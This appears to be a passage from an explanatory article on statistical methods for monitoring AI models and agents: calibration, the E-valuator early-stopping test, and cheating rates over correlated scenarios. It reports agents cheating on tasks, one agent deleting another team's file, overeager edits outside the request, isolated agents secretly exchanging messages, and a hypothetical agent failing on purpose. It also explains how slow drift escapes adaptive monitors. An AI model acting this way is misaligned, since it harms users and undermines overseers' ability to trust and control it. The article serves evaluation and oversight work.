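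Xie's main statistical point is that interactions are not independent. Users change their questions in response to earlier answers, and each answer becomes part of the context for the next. An e-process remains valid under some of this dependence, because the bet is fair as long as each stated 80% is right given everything before it. But if a model misunderstands a user's first message and so gives eight wrong answers, all labelled "80% sure", those answers alone multiply the stake by 1.5⁸, or about 26, which is enough for an alarm. Using one answer from each conversation avoids this, as with the goblin count.

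Normal operation is also hard to define when users and their questions keep changing. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a fixed baseline gives alarms for legitimate change, while a baseline that moves with recent data can miss harmful change that is slow enough. For example, if a service's accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a day and the operator compares each day with the average of the previous 30, the gap never exceeds about 1.6 points, even after 100 days, when accuracy has fallen by ten points. Keeping both baselines makes sense, with the moving one for sudden faults and the fixed one for slow decline.

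Stated probabilities avoid part of this difficulty because they come with their own baseline. Answers marked "80% sure" should be right 80% of the time whatever users ask, so the operator can test them without a record of normal behavior. Refusals, hedges and verbal habits have no such standard, so someone has to decide which changes in them are acceptable.

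## Agents: many steps, few independent trials

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs and searching the web. It may take hundreds of steps on one task, and each step depends on the ones before it. Xie therefore uses the whole interaction as the unit of analysis, rather than a single prompt and response.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, takes 50 steps on each, and states its probability of success at every step. The log contains 5,000 stated probabilities but only 100 outcomes, because all 50 steps of a task share one outcome. If the agent succeeds on 35 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 4.8 percentage points. An analyst who counted every step as a separate trial would get 0.7 points, about one-seventh of the correct value.

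Counting steps also gives long runs more weight. Suppose 50 successful runs take 20 steps each, and 50 failed runs take 60 each because the agent keeps trying until its time runs out. The agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, but only 25% of the steps belong to successful runs. If it states a 50% chance of success at every step, its confidence matches its success rate across tasks, but counting by step would make it look overconfident by 25 percentage points.

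### Habits that show only over many tasks

An agent's confidence in finishing a task and its readiness to ask for help can both be wrong in aggregate even when no single instance is. Asking a user which of two databases to change is sensible, but an agent that asks on nearly every task saves the user little work. An operator can test whether the agent asks on the right tasks by rerunning them with questions switched off. If it does, it should fail more often on the tasks where it had asked.

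An agent's effort per task can also change, as it did when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting. Small changes are hard to detect because tasks vary widely in length. For example, if about two thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical number of steps, detecting a 10% rise in steps requires roughly 1,100 tasks from each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number.

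Agents may also do more than the user requested. An agent that fixes a bug might also tidy a neighbouring function, which is harmless once but leaves the user with many unwanted changes to review if it happens on every task. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness. The reports are unverified, and nobody counted the runs that led to no complaint, so this figure doesn't show how often agents overreach. To measure that, an operator has to draw tasks at random and count those in which the agent changed something outside the request.

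### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared predicted with actual success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after it. This copy could read files but not run or change them. The table gives the average estimates:

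| When | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, in an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

A hundred tasks are plenty to establish this much overconfidence. The gap between GPT's 73% and its actual 35% is nearly eight standard errors.

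There are too few tasks to show which estimates best separate successes from failures. In random pairs of one solved and one unsolved task, GPT's estimate before the attempt was higher for the solved task 62% of the time (95% interval 50% to 75%). In the review afterwards, it was higher 58% of the time (46% to 70%). All three models separated solved from unsolved tasks slightly better before the attempt than in the ordinary review. This suggests that a plausible-looking solution misleads the reviewer, but none of the differences was significant.

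Every set of estimates made before or after the attempt had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the model's own success rate. The best score was 0.26, for Claude when looking for bugs, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20.

Confidence mostly fell during the attempt, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's average confidence probably fell past its true success rate of 27% between the halfway and three-quarter points. Checking the average at that moment would have revealed no problem, even though the estimates barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

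Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates by 11 points on good solutions and 12 on bad ones, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more on bad solutions than on good ones, which would make the estimates more informative, but these differences could be due to chance.

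Overconfidence also appears on simpler tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted which tasks they could solve better than chance.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state, at each step, the chance that the whole run would succeed. The training scored each estimate against the run's outcome, mainly with versions of the Brier score. On simulated household tasks, the expected calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12. The model improved less at ranking runs. For the first three steps of a run, the chance that it gave a successful run higher confidence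 than a failed one rose by only 5 to 10 points.

Hathidara also shows that pooling steps can make an agent's confidence look more informative than it is. In recordings of the household tasks, the trained confidence ranked a step from a successful run above one from a failed run 68% of the time. A formula that used only the step's number and the length of the output did so 79% of the time. Hathidara therefore also compared different attempts at the same task. The trained agent's confidence predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. An operator could use such confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but has less reason to use it to decide which attempts to restart.

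### E-valuator

Operators may want to stop failing runs early to save time and money. Some use a verifier, a model that scores a run after every step, usually by estimating its chance of success. If they stop any run whose score drops below a fixed limit, a long run has many chances to be stopped by a false alarm, when it would have succeeded.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores into a sequential test related to the e-processes in the previous section:

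1. Collect a few hundred past runs with their scores and outcomes, and divide them into training runs and threshold runs.
2. Use the training runs to learn, for each step number, how likely a run is to succeed given its scores so far.
3. Convert that chance into a ratio, which says how much more probable the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
4. Take the successful threshold runs and record the highest ratio that each one reached.
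5. Choose a limit that only a small share of successful runs, such as 10%, would ever exceed, with a margin for the small sample.
6. Stop a new run as soon as its ratio exceeds the limit.

For example, if 60% of past runs succeeded and the scores so far suggest a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6. If the ratio were exact, a limit of 10 would keep false alarms below 10% without any threshold runs. But the ratio is an estimate, and a variant of this fixed limit allowed too many false alarms on some datasets.

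Step 4 takes one number from each run, so the scores within a run can depend on each other in any way. The runs must still be independent of each other, and new runs must resemble the old ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three AI systems. It kept false alarms below the chosen limit every time and caught more failing runs than any other method that did so. With a false-alarm limit of 40% on one set of questions, it stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying the same limit directly to the verifier's scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones.

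In one example, using a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early cut the text the model generated by 16% and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much text and left accuracy at about 48%. The best result kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the text.

With a 30% limit, the method halted failing runs on the mathematics problems after an average of 5.5 steps, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks that take hundreds of steps. For such tasks, it would also need enough past runs of that length, because it learns a separate formula for each step number.

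### When confidence affects the outcome

An agent that revises its confidence as it works is like a forecaster who revises the chance of rain as Saturday approaches. Weather services evaluate forecasts separately for each lead time, and an operator can evaluate an agent's confidence separately for each quarter of a run.

The resemblance also allows a check that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The success rate on a set of tasks is the same whenever somebody estimates it, so calibrated estimates should have about the same average at every stage. Estimates for single tasks will rise and fall, but the average over 100 independent tasks should rarely move by more than ten points. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17% during the attempts, so at least one of those averages had to be badly wrong.

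Of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, only Gemini got better at separating successes from failures between the first and last checks during a run, the way rain forecasts normally improve as the day gets closer.

A more basic difference from weather forecasting is that an agent's forecast can change the outcome, because an agent that gives itself a low chance of success may give up or ask for help. An agent could earn a perfect Brier score by stating a 0% chance of success and then failing on purpose. Hathidara therefore rewarded success as well as accurate confidence, and reports that the trained agent's success rate did not fall.

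If an operator stops every run that E-valuator flags, no one can tell which of those runs would have succeeded, so the false alarm rate can't be measured. Letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue would make it measurable, but would waste some work.

### Counting by scenario

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each cheating run is wrong on its own, so this is an example of counting only, not of an aggregate failure. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

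Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives each model's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The average rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, because one scenario may offer an easy way to cheat and another none. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator carries out 1,000 runs, 40 in each of 25 scenarios, and that runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The formula used earlier for tournament questions on one theme then gives

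effective sample size = 1,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) = about 79

If the agent cheats in 20% of runs, the margin of error is ±8.8 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 for 1,000 independent runs. Adding scenarios helps far more than repeating them:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 57 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 79 |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 83 |
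| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If every scenario has the same number of runs, the evaluator can calculate the cheating rate in each scenario and treat the 25 rates as 25 observations, without knowing the correlation. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of these rates divided by √25. This may still be too small if scenarios in the same environment resemble each other.

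The correction matters when the scenarios are meant to represent other tasks the agent might face. Someone who cares only about these 25 scenarios can treat them as fixed and narrow the margin of error by running more repeats.

For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just outside that interval but also has a margin of error, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. Since every model ran on the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would be a more sensitive test.

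Run length can also distort such comparisons. The monitor in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, labels both single actions and whole runs, and records whether a model cheated at any point. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of cheating at each step, independent of the other steps, it would cheat at least once in about 10% of 100-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs.

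### When nothing has happened yet

An agent that never cheated in a test may still cheat sometimes. If it cheats in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no cheating can't rule out rates below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,000 independent runs, 3/n is 0.3%.

For an effective sample of 79, the upper limit on the cheating rate is 3.8%. But a record with no cheating contains no information about how strongly the runs are correlated, so a cautious evaluator would count only the 25 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 12%.

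The same arithmetic determines how many runs E-valuator needs. With Sadhuka and colleagues' settings, a false alarm limit of 10% requires at least 49 successful threshold runs, because 0.91⁴⁹ is just under 1%. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time would need about 140 runs to produce 49 successes.

### Groups of agents

Agents that can see each other's work are not independent even if they have different tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, the rate was 94%. A cheating rate measured on isolated agents may therefore be far below the rate in a team.

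In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the correlation between agents in a network were 0.3, all 256 would give the evaluator only as much information as about three independent agents, so the evaluator would need many separate networks. Agents that are meant to be isolated can also communicate without the evaluator's knowledge. In July 2026, according to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked alone in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

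Helm and colleagues found the trade-off between fixed and moving baselines, discussed in the previous section, in simulations of five agents that learned by asking each other questions. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. The researchers compared the agents' answers at different times and summarised the group's state in one number per time step. Their control chart raised an alarm when this number moved too many standard deviations from its average in a reference period.

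With a reference period fixed at steps 100 to 300, the chart later gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A moving reference period of the latest 200 steps avoided most of these. The researchers then made one agent start giving a meaningless reply to the others' questions, up to 75% of the time. The moving chart clearly detected the fault when it developed over 10 steps but largely missed it when it developed over 800, even though the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed lower. Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently gradual change can escape any chart that adapts in this way, up to a limit that depends on the system.

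The simulation calculated the summary number from the whole period, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have. However, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed, which suggests a practical safeguard. An operator can check accuracy on such questions against a fixed limit. This would reveal a slow decline only if the decline affected those questions, so they need to resemble the group's real work.
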